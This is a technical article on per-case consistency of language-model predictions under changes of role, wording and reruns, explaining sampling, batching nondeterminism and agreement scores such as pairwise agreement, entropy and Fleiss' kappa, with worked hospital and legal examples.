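# Consistency of Language-Model Predictions on Individual Cases When the Role in the Prompt Changes

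## What it means for a prediction to flip

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. After training on a large amount of writing and further tuning to follow instructions, it can also decide cases. A user might give it a patient's record and ask whether the patient needs to be admitted to the hospital, or give it the facts of a lawsuit and ask which side should win. A *case* is one such input, with its facts held fixed, and a *prediction* is the model's label or decision for that case.

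A *run* is one call to the model with one prompt on one case. A prediction *flips* if it changes when someone repeats the run or changes the prompt without changing the facts. *Per-case consistency* is the degree to which the predictions for one case agree over a stated set of prompts and runs. It can be high for one patient and low for the next, even with the same model and prompts. Most users never observe it because they make one call and act on that *single-pass prediction*, which looks the same whether or not a second call would have reversed it.

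### How a prompt becomes an answer

A prompt for deciding a case usually has a general instruction, a role, a question and the facts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provides a separate field for what it calls the system prompt, which holds context and instructions such as a goal or a role. The question and the facts travel in an ordinary message. A developer might write "You are an emergency physician. Answer yes or no." in the system prompt, and put "Does this patient need admission?" and the record in the message. That is a *role-conditioned prompt*. Swapping the physician for a hospital administrator makes a second one for the same case. Changing the question to "Is admission necessary for this patient?" is a *rewording*, a change of phrasing or format that leaves the meaning the same. (A new role may or may not leave the meaning the same, which is a harder matter.)

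Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the application joins instructions, conversation and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model does not process them as separate fields. The model uses this sequence to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. An operation called attention lets the calculation at the last position use information from all earlier positions. A sentence about the model's role is therefore part of the same calculation as the patient's blood pressure, and how much it changes the scores for "yes" and "no" can depend on everything else in the record.

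A formula called the softmax then turns scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer's refund request with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature differs between the columns, which give each step's probability to the nearest percent:

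| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask a question | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

The decoder is the procedure that selects a token from these probabilities. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so here the model would look up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1, the model would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and do something else in the rest, even with the same customer and prompt. When there are only two possible answers, the gap between their scores determines their probabilities at a given temperature. At temperature 1, a gap of 4 gives the leading answer a probability of about 98%, and a gap of 0.1 gives it about 52%.

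Most answers contain more than one token. The model appends each selected token to the context and computes new scores from the longer text, so one different word early on changes the input to every later step. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering selects many tokens before its final "yes" or "no", so two runs that first differ in the second sentence may reach different conclusions.

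### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero is the obvious way to stop answers from varying between runs, but it does not always work. The formula is undefined at zero because it would divide by zero, so software generally decodes greedily instead, with no random draw. The same prompt should then give the same answer, but according to Anthropic's API reference, results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0.

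The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Rounding makes results vary between runs only if the order of addition changes, which can happen on hosted services because they save time by processing many customers' requests in batches. As *LLM-42* (2026) describes, the same request may be batched with different requests on different occasions, and the routines that add up the numbers change their order of addition with the size of the batch, so the scores differ very slightly. The Thinking Machines post, in the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, identifies variation in load,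 and therefore in batch size, as the main reason that nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic, whatever type of processor they run on.

A tiny difference in scores can change the top-scoring token only where two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on fixed texts one at a time, repeated those runs as a control, and then ran each text in a batch of 32. The control matched the first runs exactly. Batching changed the top-scoring token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). At all 62, the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of steps overall.

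Even a rate of 0.19% per token adds up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, and without the corrective training they were testing, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the generated texts differed in at least one token depending on whether the model ran alone or in a batch. Many of those differences would not change the final number, so the figure does not estimate how many predictions flip. They also found that batching had no effect at certain text lengths. With a text of 512 tokens, the model's results were identical at every batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens a batch of 8 changed the scores at more than half the steps. Seeing no variation at one prompt length is therefore little evidence of consistency at another. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the number and type of processors also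 changed both the outputs and the accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

Engineers can remove the effect, but doing so slows the server. Thinking Machines Lab published routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, and obtained identical outputs from 1,000 repeated runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced throughput, the amount of work a server completes in a given time, by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, later integrated the routines and reduced the overhead to about 34%. The slowdown gives providers that sell capacity a reason to leave such routines off.

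Users of several recent commercial models cannot set the temperature to zero. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), any temperature other than the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October. The company's earlier reference lists the default as 1.0. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the value 1. Predictions from models like these are random draws, so a researcher cannot use them to reproduce an older experiment that set the temperature to zero to keep chance out. If someone runs two prompts once each and gets different answers, the difference may be due to chance rather than the prompts.

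### Equal accuracy, different cases

The usual way to compare two prompts is to run both on cases with known answers and count the correct predictions. The count conceals flips. Suppose there are ten yes/no cases and three prompts, each correct on eight:

| Cases | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | right |

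All three prompts score 80%. Prompts A and B produce errors on the same two cases, and because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, their predictions are identical on all ten. Prompts A and C produce errors on different cases, so their predictions differ on four of the ten. Switching from A to C therefore reverses the decision for four people, but the scores alone would make B and C look like equally good substitutes for A.

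How far can this go? Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two prompts, and let b be the share of cases that both get wrong. With two possible answers, the prompts disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. The first prompt errs alone on a share e₁ − b of the cases and the second errs alone on e₂ − b, so

share of cases that differ = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Accuracy does not measure the overlap b, which can be no larger than the smaller of the two error rates. At that value, the formula reduces to |e₁ − e₂|, the least possible disagreement. The overlap also cannot be less than 0 or less than e₁ + e₂ − 1, because if the error rates add up to more than 1, some errors must fall on the same cases. The greatest possible disagreement is therefore the smaller of e₁ + e₂ and 2 − e₁ − e₂.

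When there are two possible answers and two prompts are each 80% accurate, anywhere from 0 to 40% of their predictions can differ. If their errors were independent, 32% would differ. The maximum falls as accuracy rises. At 95% accuracy it is 10%, which is still 1,000 people in a docket of 10,000, even though the two prompts have identical accuracy scores. With three or more possible answers, the range can be wider because two prompts can both be wrong and still disagree. If the prompts' error rates are e₁ and e₂, the minimum is still |e₁ − e₂|, but the maximum becomes e₁ + e₂, capped at 100%.

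### Two earlier lines of research

The same arithmetic appeared in machine learning before anyone applied it to prompts. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied cases where several models for classifying people fit the same past data almost equally well. They used the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where such models make conflicting predictions. Their smallest example has 100 data points and four classifiers, each of which draws a straight line between the two classes. Each classifier errs on 25 points that the other three get right, so any two disagree on 50 points, the full e₁ + e₂, and all four agree on none.

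Marx and colleagues proposed two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of individuals whose prediction would change under at least one of the competing models. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose prediction would change in a switch to any single competitor. They proved that discrepancy cannot exceed 2R + ε, where R is the error rate of the original model and ε is the extra error allowed to a competitor. This is the earlier e₁ + e₂ limit, with R for one model and R + ε for the other. Results on real data were less extreme than in the toy example, but still concerning. On the ProPublica COMPAS dataset, which is used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed the prediction for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, at least one near-equal model changed the prediction.

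*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) applies the idea to language models by holding the model fixed and varying the prompt. It tests multiple-choice questions under changes of format, such as reordering the options, and takes the option the model scores as most likely as its answer, so random sampling plays no part. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the open model GPT-NeoX-20B averaged 29% accuracy and varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts, but its answer changed on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its accuracy varied about three times as much, but only 23% of its answers changed. The benchmark with the steadier accuracy therefore had more flips. GPT-NeoX-20B dates from 2022 and got most of these questions wrong. Error rates that high allow almost any amount of disagreement between prompts, so these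 percentages are a poor guide to current models.

Research on prompt sensitivity, the second line, mostly looked at averages. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the main studies of 2023 and 2024. Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and showed that paraphrasing an instruction could change which model ranked first. Cao and colleagues reported a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a large open model of the time. Gaps this large do entail flips, because the share of predictions that change is at least |e₁ − e₂|, so a difference of 76 points means that at least 76% of the predictions changed. However, a small gap can hide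 many flips and is not enough to show that a model is robust. Ganesh and colleagues note that the creators of several benchmarks stopped after finding that paraphrasing barely changed the average, without examining individual questions.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues argued early, in *ProSA* (2024), that a stable score for a whole dataset could hide questions on which a model was right under some prompts and wrong under others. They ran eight open models on four benchmarks with twelve prompts per question, three of which assigned the model a role. Sadrieh's experiments on four more recent models suggest why the averages mislead. The combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability per example, and for more than 70% on some tasks. One phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so a developer who picks the prompt with the highest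 average score is still using a poor prompt for some cases.

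## Scores for the consistency of a single case

A score for one case starts from a tally of the model's answers. Suppose someone runs N prompts on the case, once each, and n(y) of them produce the answer y. If eight role prompts ask whether a patient needs admission and seven of the predictions are "yes", then N = 8 and n(yes) = 7. Most of the scores in use reduce this tally to a single number. The scores measure different properties, so two studies can both report "consistency" and mean different things by it.

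### Modal share, pairwise agreement, entropy and unanimity

The *modal share* is the share of runs that give the most frequent answer:

modal share = max n(y) / N

One score for a case's consistency is the chance that a run picked at random from the set returns the case's usual answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) calculate it for each question in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* and call it the "consistency ratio".

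*Pairwise agreement* is the probability that two different runs, drawn at random, give the same answer:

pairwise agreement = Σ n(y) · (n(y) − 1) / (N · (N − 1))

where the sum runs over the answers. It suits a situation in which two clinicians put the same patient to the model with different prompts and then compare results. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use it to check whether extra training makes a model steadier across prompt formats. When there are only two answers, with counts B₀ and B₁ that add up to B, the formula becomes 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)). Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced that version as *self-consistency*. They were studying ordinary classifiers. They trained 100 of them on different random samples of the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and found one defendant for whom all 100 predictions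 agreed and another for whom the prediction was effectively a coin toss. Ganesh and colleagues later carried the definition over to prompts. (In work on language models, "self-consistency" often means something else, namely sampling several answers and taking the majority.)

*Entropy* measures how spread out the answers are. With p(y) = n(y) / N,

entropy = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

in units called bits. It is 0 when every run agrees, 1 when two answers split the runs evenly, and 2 when four answers do. *Unanimity* is the simplest condition: either every recorded run gives the same answer or it does not. It answers the question "did anything in this set change the prediction?", and it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of runs grows.

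Now suppose a hospital tries eight role prompts, from emergency physician to administrator, once each on four patients.

| Patient | Yes–no | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | The same, with replacement | Entropy (bits) | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 7–1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.54 | no |
| C | 5–3 | 0.625 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.95 | no |
| D | 4–4 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 1 | no |

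For patient C, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to draw one run and then another. In 5 × 4 = 20 of them both answers are "yes", and in 3 × 2 = 6 both are "no", so the pairwise agreement is 26/56, or 0.46.

When there are two possible answers, modal share, pairwise agreement and entropy rank cases in the same order because each depends only on the size of the minority. However, they can make the same split look very different. If one prompt out of eight produces a different answer from the rest, the modal share is still 0.875, but entropy is already more than half of its maximum.

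When more than two answers are possible, cases with the same modal share can differ in pairwise agreement and entropy. Suppose the model must choose among several diagnoses, and five of eight prompts produce the same one. If the other three all produce the same alternative, the pairwise agreement is 0.46 and the entropy is 0.95 bits. If they produce three different alternatives, the agreement falls to 0.36 and the entropy rises to 1.55 bits. The modal share is 0.625 in both cases because it ignores how the answers outside the largest group are distributed. A doctor would probably want to know whether the answers are split between two diagnoses or spread over four.

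Some researchers rescale entropy to run from 0 to 1, but their formulas differ. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, divide it by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) divides it by the logarithm of the number of possible answers and subtracts the result from 1. If eight paraphrases split evenly between two possible answers, the first formula gives a normalised entropy of 0.33, which looks fairly stable, while the second gives a consensus of 0, the worst possible value.

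### Drawing with and without replacement

Patient D's prompts split evenly, but the pairwise agreement is 0.43 rather than 0.5 because a run is never paired with itself. If the first run drawn is a "yes", only three of the remaining seven are "yes", and 3/7 is 0.43. Cooper and colleagues point out the same effect in their own scores, where the lowest possible value with 101 classifiers is about 0.495.

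The alternative is to put the first run back before drawing again, so that a run can be paired with itself. The formula is then simply Σ p(y)², and patient D scores 0.5. Faghih and colleagues use this version, subtracted from 1 to give a rate of mismatch. The two versions are related by

with replacement = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × without replacement

so drawing with replacement always gives the higher figure unless the runs are unanimous, and the difference shrinks as N grows.

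Whether to draw the runs with or without replacement depends on the question. If the eight prompts are a sample and the aim is to estimate how often the answers to two newly drawn prompts would agree, the runs should be drawn without replacement. If a model answers by tossing a fair coin on every run, two of its answers agree half the time, and the score without replacement averages 0.5 for any number of runs. With replacement, the average is 0.75 for two runs and 0.56 for eight, so making fewer runs makes the model look more consistent. Drawing with replacement makes sense when the eight prompts are the only ones in use, each always gets the same answer, and two users may happen to choose the same one.

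Cut-offs need the same care, because their effect depends on the number of prompts. Ganesh and colleagues call a question *prompt-sensitive* if its self-consistency is below 0.8. A single differing answer makes a question prompt-sensitive under eight prompts, where the score falls to 0.75, but not under ten, where it is exactly 0.8.

### Scores based on correctness or probability

The scores so far do not require anyone to know the right answer. The score in the ProSA framework does, at least for questions that have one. Zhuo and colleagues let Y be 1 if the prediction under a prompt is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and average the difference over all pairs of prompts:

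S = Σ |Y(i) − Y(j)| / (N(N − 1)/2)

where the sum counts each pair once. S is the chance that switching from one prompt to another changes whether the model is right. For open-ended tasks, Y is a quality grade between 0 and 1 instead, and S is the average difference in grade.

On yes/no questions, S is 1 minus the pairwise agreement, because a change of answer is always a change of correctness. The four patients score 0, 0.25, 0.54 and 0.57. With more options, S does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. If the right answer is A, and six of twelve prompts lead to B and the other six to C, S is 0, the score of a perfectly stable case, although only 45% of prompt pairs agree. This matters for ProSA's own experiments, which include questions with four and five options. S is useful for measuring how much a benchmark result depends on the prompt, but it does not detect when a change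 of prompt would give a patient a different wrong treatment.

The average of S over a dataset is the *PromptSensiScore*, and Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a value below 0.1 as high robustness. With their twelve prompts, two quite different models could both have an average of 0.1. In one, a single prompt disagrees with the other eleven on 60% of the cases, and all twelve agree on the rest. In the other, the prompts split six to six on 18% of the cases and agree on the rest.

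Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, objected to measures based on accuracy for much the same reason: they cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer to every prompt. Their own index uses the model's probabilities. If x(i) is a prompt, y(i) is the response to it and L(j) is the length of response y(j) in tokens, then

ψ = (1 / (N(N − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/L(j)) · |ln( P(y(j) | x(i)) / P(y(j) | x(j)) )|

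ψ measures how much the probability of the response to one prompt changes under another prompt, adjusted for the response's length and averaged over all pairs of prompts. POSIX is the mean of ψ over a dataset.

This makes POSIX sensitive to changes in probability that leave the answer the same, as Chatterjee and colleagues intended. Suppose that two prompts both lead to a one-token "yes", with a probability of 0.99 under one and 0.60 under the other. The answer stays the same, but ψ is 0.50. If "yes" instead has a probability of 0.51 under one prompt and 0.49 under the other, and the model gives the likelier answer each time, the prediction flips but ψ is only 0.04. POSIX can therefore rank a case that flips as more stable than one that does not. It measures how far a prompt moves the model's probabilities, so it is a poor substitute for counting flips. Calculating it also requires access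 to those probabilities, not just the answers.

### From one case to a whole benchmark

Researchers usually publish one number for a dataset, and each way of summarizing the cases discards different information. When Ganesh and colleagues apply *ambiguity* to prompts instead of competing classifiers, it is the share of cases for which the prompts do not all produce the same prediction. For the four patients it is 75%. It counts patient B, for whom only one prompt produced a different prediction, the same as patient D, whose predictions are split about evenly.

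Averaging a per-case score keeps some of that difference. The four patients have a mean pairwise agreement of 0.66 and a mean modal share of 0.75. The ambiguity is also 75%, but this is a coincidence, since it measures something different. An average still doesn't show whether the flips are spread thinly across cases or concentrated in a few. Cooper and colleagues dealt with this by plotting the whole distribution. Across 101 random forest classifiers, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

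Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on rewordings of factual and mathematical questions and summarized the same runs in several ways. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 39.8% of the questions received conflicting labels across the rewordings. On 21.8%, the label for the original wording differed from the majority label. Accuracy by majority vote was only 2.3 percentage points below accuracy on the original wording. The 21.8% is the closest to what a user of single-pass predictions would care about, because it compares one prompt with the usual result. The labels for factual questions were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so these figures, like ProSA's S, miss changes from one wrong answer to another and probably understate the number of flips.

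*Fleiss' kappa* is an older summary, made for human raters who sort the same items into categories. In this setting the prompts take the place of the raters. As Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out, its starting point is the pairwise agreement of each case, calculated without replacement and averaged over all cases. Call that average Pₒ. Kappa then subtracts the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

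κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = Σ q(y)²

where q(y) is the share of all answers, pooled over every case, that are y. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Because Pₑ pools all the cases, kappa cannot be a score for one case, and it can change when no case has become more or less consistent. In the table, "yes" makes up 24 of the 32 answers, so Pₑ is 0.625 and kappa is 0.10. If patient B's answers had been seven "no" and one "yes" instead, every per-case score would be the same, but "yes" would make up only 18 of the 32 answers. Pₑ would then fall to 0.51, and kappa would rise to 0.31.

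The effect becomes extreme when nearly all answers are the same, as when a model screens for something rare. Suppose eight prompts each screen 100 patients. All eight are negative for 95 of the patients, and for each of the other five, exactly one prompt is positive. The mean pairwise agreement is 98.75%, but chance agreement is 98.76%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Statisticians call this the *kappa paradox*, and it also affects Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear when one of two outcomes accounts for more than 60% of cases.

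Some published studies report a low kappa despite high agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which deals with extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave identical ratings to 78.6% of items on one scale and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. The formula cannot give zero for complete agreement. When Pₒ is 1, kappa is 1, or undefined (0/0) if the raters gave every model the same score. A person or software must have entered that zero by convention.

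Many researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two answers, its Pₑ is 2q(1 − q), where q is the pooled share of either answer, so it is small when kappa's is large. In the screening example, AC1 is 0.99. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the dispute over AC1. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao recommend AC1 when answers are skewed and samples are small, because it varied less in their simulations. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 assumes a different model of chance, so it measures something different from kappa rather than repairing it.

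Kappa's defenders are right that a model that answers "no" to everything is perfectly consistent but useless. Hejabi and colleagues dropped Fleiss' kappa because of the paradox but warned about such collapsed models, and their results contain a likely example. The small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had 85% pairwise agreement across prompts on each of two language tasks, but its average F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies the right labels, was 78 on one task and 11 on the other. They addressed this by reporting agreement and F1 side by side. That seems better than correcting for chance, at least for individual cases, because whether a patient's prediction will change under another prompt does not depend on how many other patients received the same answer.

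### Answers that are not simple labels

Counting identical answers works for "admit" and "do not admit". Many tasks are less tidy.

**Ordered labels.** Emergency departments often sort patients into five levels of urgency. If seven prompts give level 2 and one gives level 3, the pairwise agreement is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the odd one gives level 5, which is a far more serious disagreement. A standard solution is to give partial credit to near misses. *PrivDev* (2026), a study that matches data types in software to a privacy vocabulary, uses the quadratic weight

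w = 1 − (difference between the labels / largest possible difference)²

On a five-level scale, a pair one level apart has a weight of 0.94 and a pair three levels apart has a weight of 0.44. Averaging the weights over all pairs gives 0.98 for the patient with the stray level 3 and 0.86 for the patient with the stray level 5. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports a weighted kappa of 0.91 even on the scale where its raters disagreed most, because their disagreements were always by just one level.

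The weights are the same for all steps of the same size, although some of these steps often matter more than others. If the hospital treats levels 1 and 2 immediately and lets level 3 wait, the flip from 2 to 3 changes what happens to the patient, while a flip from 4 to 5 may not. A score of 0.98 would not show this difference. Converting each level into the action that follows and counting agreement on the action avoids the problem.

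When predictions are numbers, pairwise agreement can be zero even if the predictions are close. For example, eight prompts that ask for a damages award may produce eight different amounts within a few dollars of each other. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) evaluates models that grade other outputs using the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the mean. It treats values up to 0.10 as consistent. For Gemini 2.5, the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 on text-grading tasks and exceeded 1 on image-grading tasks.

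Dividing by the mean makes sense for quantities such as prices, where an error of $5,000 matters less on a larger sum. It is misleading when the mean is near zero. If half the prompts predict that a company's earnings will fall by 1% and half that they will rise by 3%, the coefficient is 2. If they instead predict rises of 49% and 53%, the spread is the same but the coefficient is 0.04. A low coefficient can also hide a flip. Awards of $95,000 from four prompts and $105,000 from the other four have a coefficient of 0.05, well within the limit, but if a different procedure applies above $100,000, the prompts are evenly split on which procedure to use.

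**Refusals and unreadable answers.** Kamal and colleagues divide by the number of *valid* prompt variants, which is reasonable if the invalid ones are rare accidents. But if four prompts lead to "yes" and four to a refusal, the modal share is 1 when refusals are excluded and 0.5 when they count as an answer. Faghih and colleagues count abstention as an answer with its own label. This is the better choice for a decision about a person, because a refusal under one role and a "yes" under another lead to different treatment.

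An answer that the researcher's software cannot read is a separate case, since the fault may lie in the software. Kamal and colleagues convert answers to a common form before comparing them, so that "1" and "A" count as the same choice if they refer to the same option. Reordered options also need this step, because the letter for the same option changes when the option moves. Reordering had by far the largest effect in their results, with a mean modal share of 0.41, against 0.91 for paraphrased instructions. On opinion questions, reordering lowered the share to 0.33. They tracked the correct answer through each reordering, but opinion questions have no correct answer. If the letters were not mapped back to the original options for those questions, some of that drop reflects moved labels rather than changes in the model's choice.

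Two free-text answers are almost never identical, so someone has to decide when they count as the same answer. One way is to give each answer a label and then apply the ordinary scores to the labels. Faghih and colleagues had four language models judge every factual answer, and accepted a label only if at least three of them, including both OpenAI models, agreed. However, a judge may label two equivalent answers differently, which creates a flip that the tested model did not make. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions for this reason.

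Another way is to measure how similar the texts are. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a general method that gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, then combines these values into one score for the case. Pairwise agreement is the special case that gives identical answers 1 and all others 0, then takes the average. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times, which gives 28 pairs of runs. Cosine similarity, which compares texts after a program has converted them into lists of numbers, averaged 0.92 for factual questions such as the publication reference, but 0.55 for questions that asked for justifications.

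Longer answers can vary in wording and still mean the same thing, so this result does not show that the substance of the model's justifications changed nearly half the time. The more dangerous error is to treat contradictory answers as consistent because their wording is similar. "The patient needs admission" and "The patient does not need admission" share almost all their words, and *A Reference-Free Score* warns that cosine distance can place contradictory claims close together. The paper uses a separate model to test whether each claim implies the other. It also compares the reasoning behind matching answers, because runs that all end in "yes" may give contradictory explanations, which none of the tallies in this section would detect.

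### Scores that cannot fail

Some scores have a floor well above zero, so a result near the floor can look impressive. If a model chooses among K options in each of N runs, the most frequent answer must appear in at least N/K runs, rounded up. With five runs and two options, that is three runs, so the modal share is at least 0.6 even if the model answers at random.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a mean modal share of 0.923 over 200 test items, each repeated five times with two possible results, agreement or disagreement. A fair coin would average 0.69 on this test, so the score should be compared with 0.69 rather than zero, though it is still far higher. Over eight runs a fair coin would average 0.64, slightly more than patient C's 0.625, so a 5–3 split is no evidence of a preference.

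In a study of AI values, *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, a long series of forced choices between two options, such as security and universal welfare, at temperature zero. Each combination of options and circumstances had five variants. All five choices were the same in 57.4% to 69.2% of the sets, depending on the model. Lee also reports "majority consistency", meaning that at least three of the five choices agreed, which was 100% for every model. Lee takes this as confirmation that the models have genuine, stable preferences.

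Five choices between two options always contain a majority of at least three, so any model, or a fair coin, would score 100% on this measure, and the score is no evidence of a leaning. Full agreement across all five choices is more informative because it does not always occur. A fair coin would produce it in 6.25% of sets, and the observed rates are far higher, so the models clearly do have leanings. If each choice were independent and the strength of preference were the same throughout, the observed rates would correspond to picking the favoured option about 90% to 93% of the time.

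Lee also repeated some of the prompts unchanged after three to four weeks, and the models made the same choice in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases. Lee compares this with the rate of full agreement and concludes that most of the instability comes from the scenario's framing rather than chance. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because two choices match more easily than five. If the runs are independent, a retest agreement of 91.7% implies that five identical prompts would all agree at least 80% of the time, and 98.6% implies at least 97%. Both are well above the observed 57% to 69%, so the variants had an effect beyond chance.

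The nature of that effect is less clear, because the facts of the case were not fixed. The prompts told the model to invent a concrete dilemma that matched the stated conditions and then to choose, and it wrote a new dilemma for each variant. One dilemma may put more lives at risk than another, which would be a good reason to choose differently. Full agreement in this study is therefore not per-case consistency, and a changed choice is not necessarily a flip.

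## Telling a prompt effect from run-to-run noise

A prediction that changes with the role may have changed by chance, even when the facts of the case stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict from one patient's record whether the patient will be admitted. It runs the record once with the model as an emergency physician and once as an administrator, and gets "yes" and "no". If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 under both roles, the role has no effect, but the two answers will still differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of such comparisons. A model that always answers "yes" as a physician and "no" as an administrator would also give this pair of answers. The hospital can only tell these two models apart by running each role again with the same prompt.

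Reruns can show that an effect is much smaller than it first appears. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) compares the brands that chat systems recommended for different personas. It measures the overlap between two sets of recommendations as the number of brands in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.42 to 0.51 between runs with the same persona and 0.22 to 0.35 between runs with different personas. Changing the persona therefore lowered the overlap by only 0.12 to 0.20, a much smaller effect than the overlap between different personas suggests on its own.

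Changing the prompt sometimes alters a model's answers clearly more than rerunning the same prompt does. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model acting as a judge at temperature zero gave the same outcome label in 96.7% and 93.3% of cases on two unchanged reruns, with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, but keeping their definitions word for word, lowered it to 0.57.

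### What a few runs can establish

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, shows how quickly unanimity becomes rarer as the number of runs grows. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The model is equally consistent in both tests, but eight runs give it more chances to produce the rarer answer.

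A unanimous result also leaves room for a fair amount of dissent. Let d be the *dissent rate*, the probability that a run gives some other answer than the one observed so far. The chance of seeing no dissent in k runs is (1 − d)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives the highest dissent rate that the runs have not ruled out at 95% confidence:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs | Chance that all agree, if the usual answer has probability 0.9 | Highest dissent rate not ruled out by unanimous runs |
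|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 8 | 43% | 31% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% |

After twenty unanimous runs, the dissent rate could therefore still be as high as about 14%, or one patient in seven if all the hospital's cases were like this one. After only three, the opposite answer could still be the model's usual one. For more than about ten runs, 3/k approximates the limit well.

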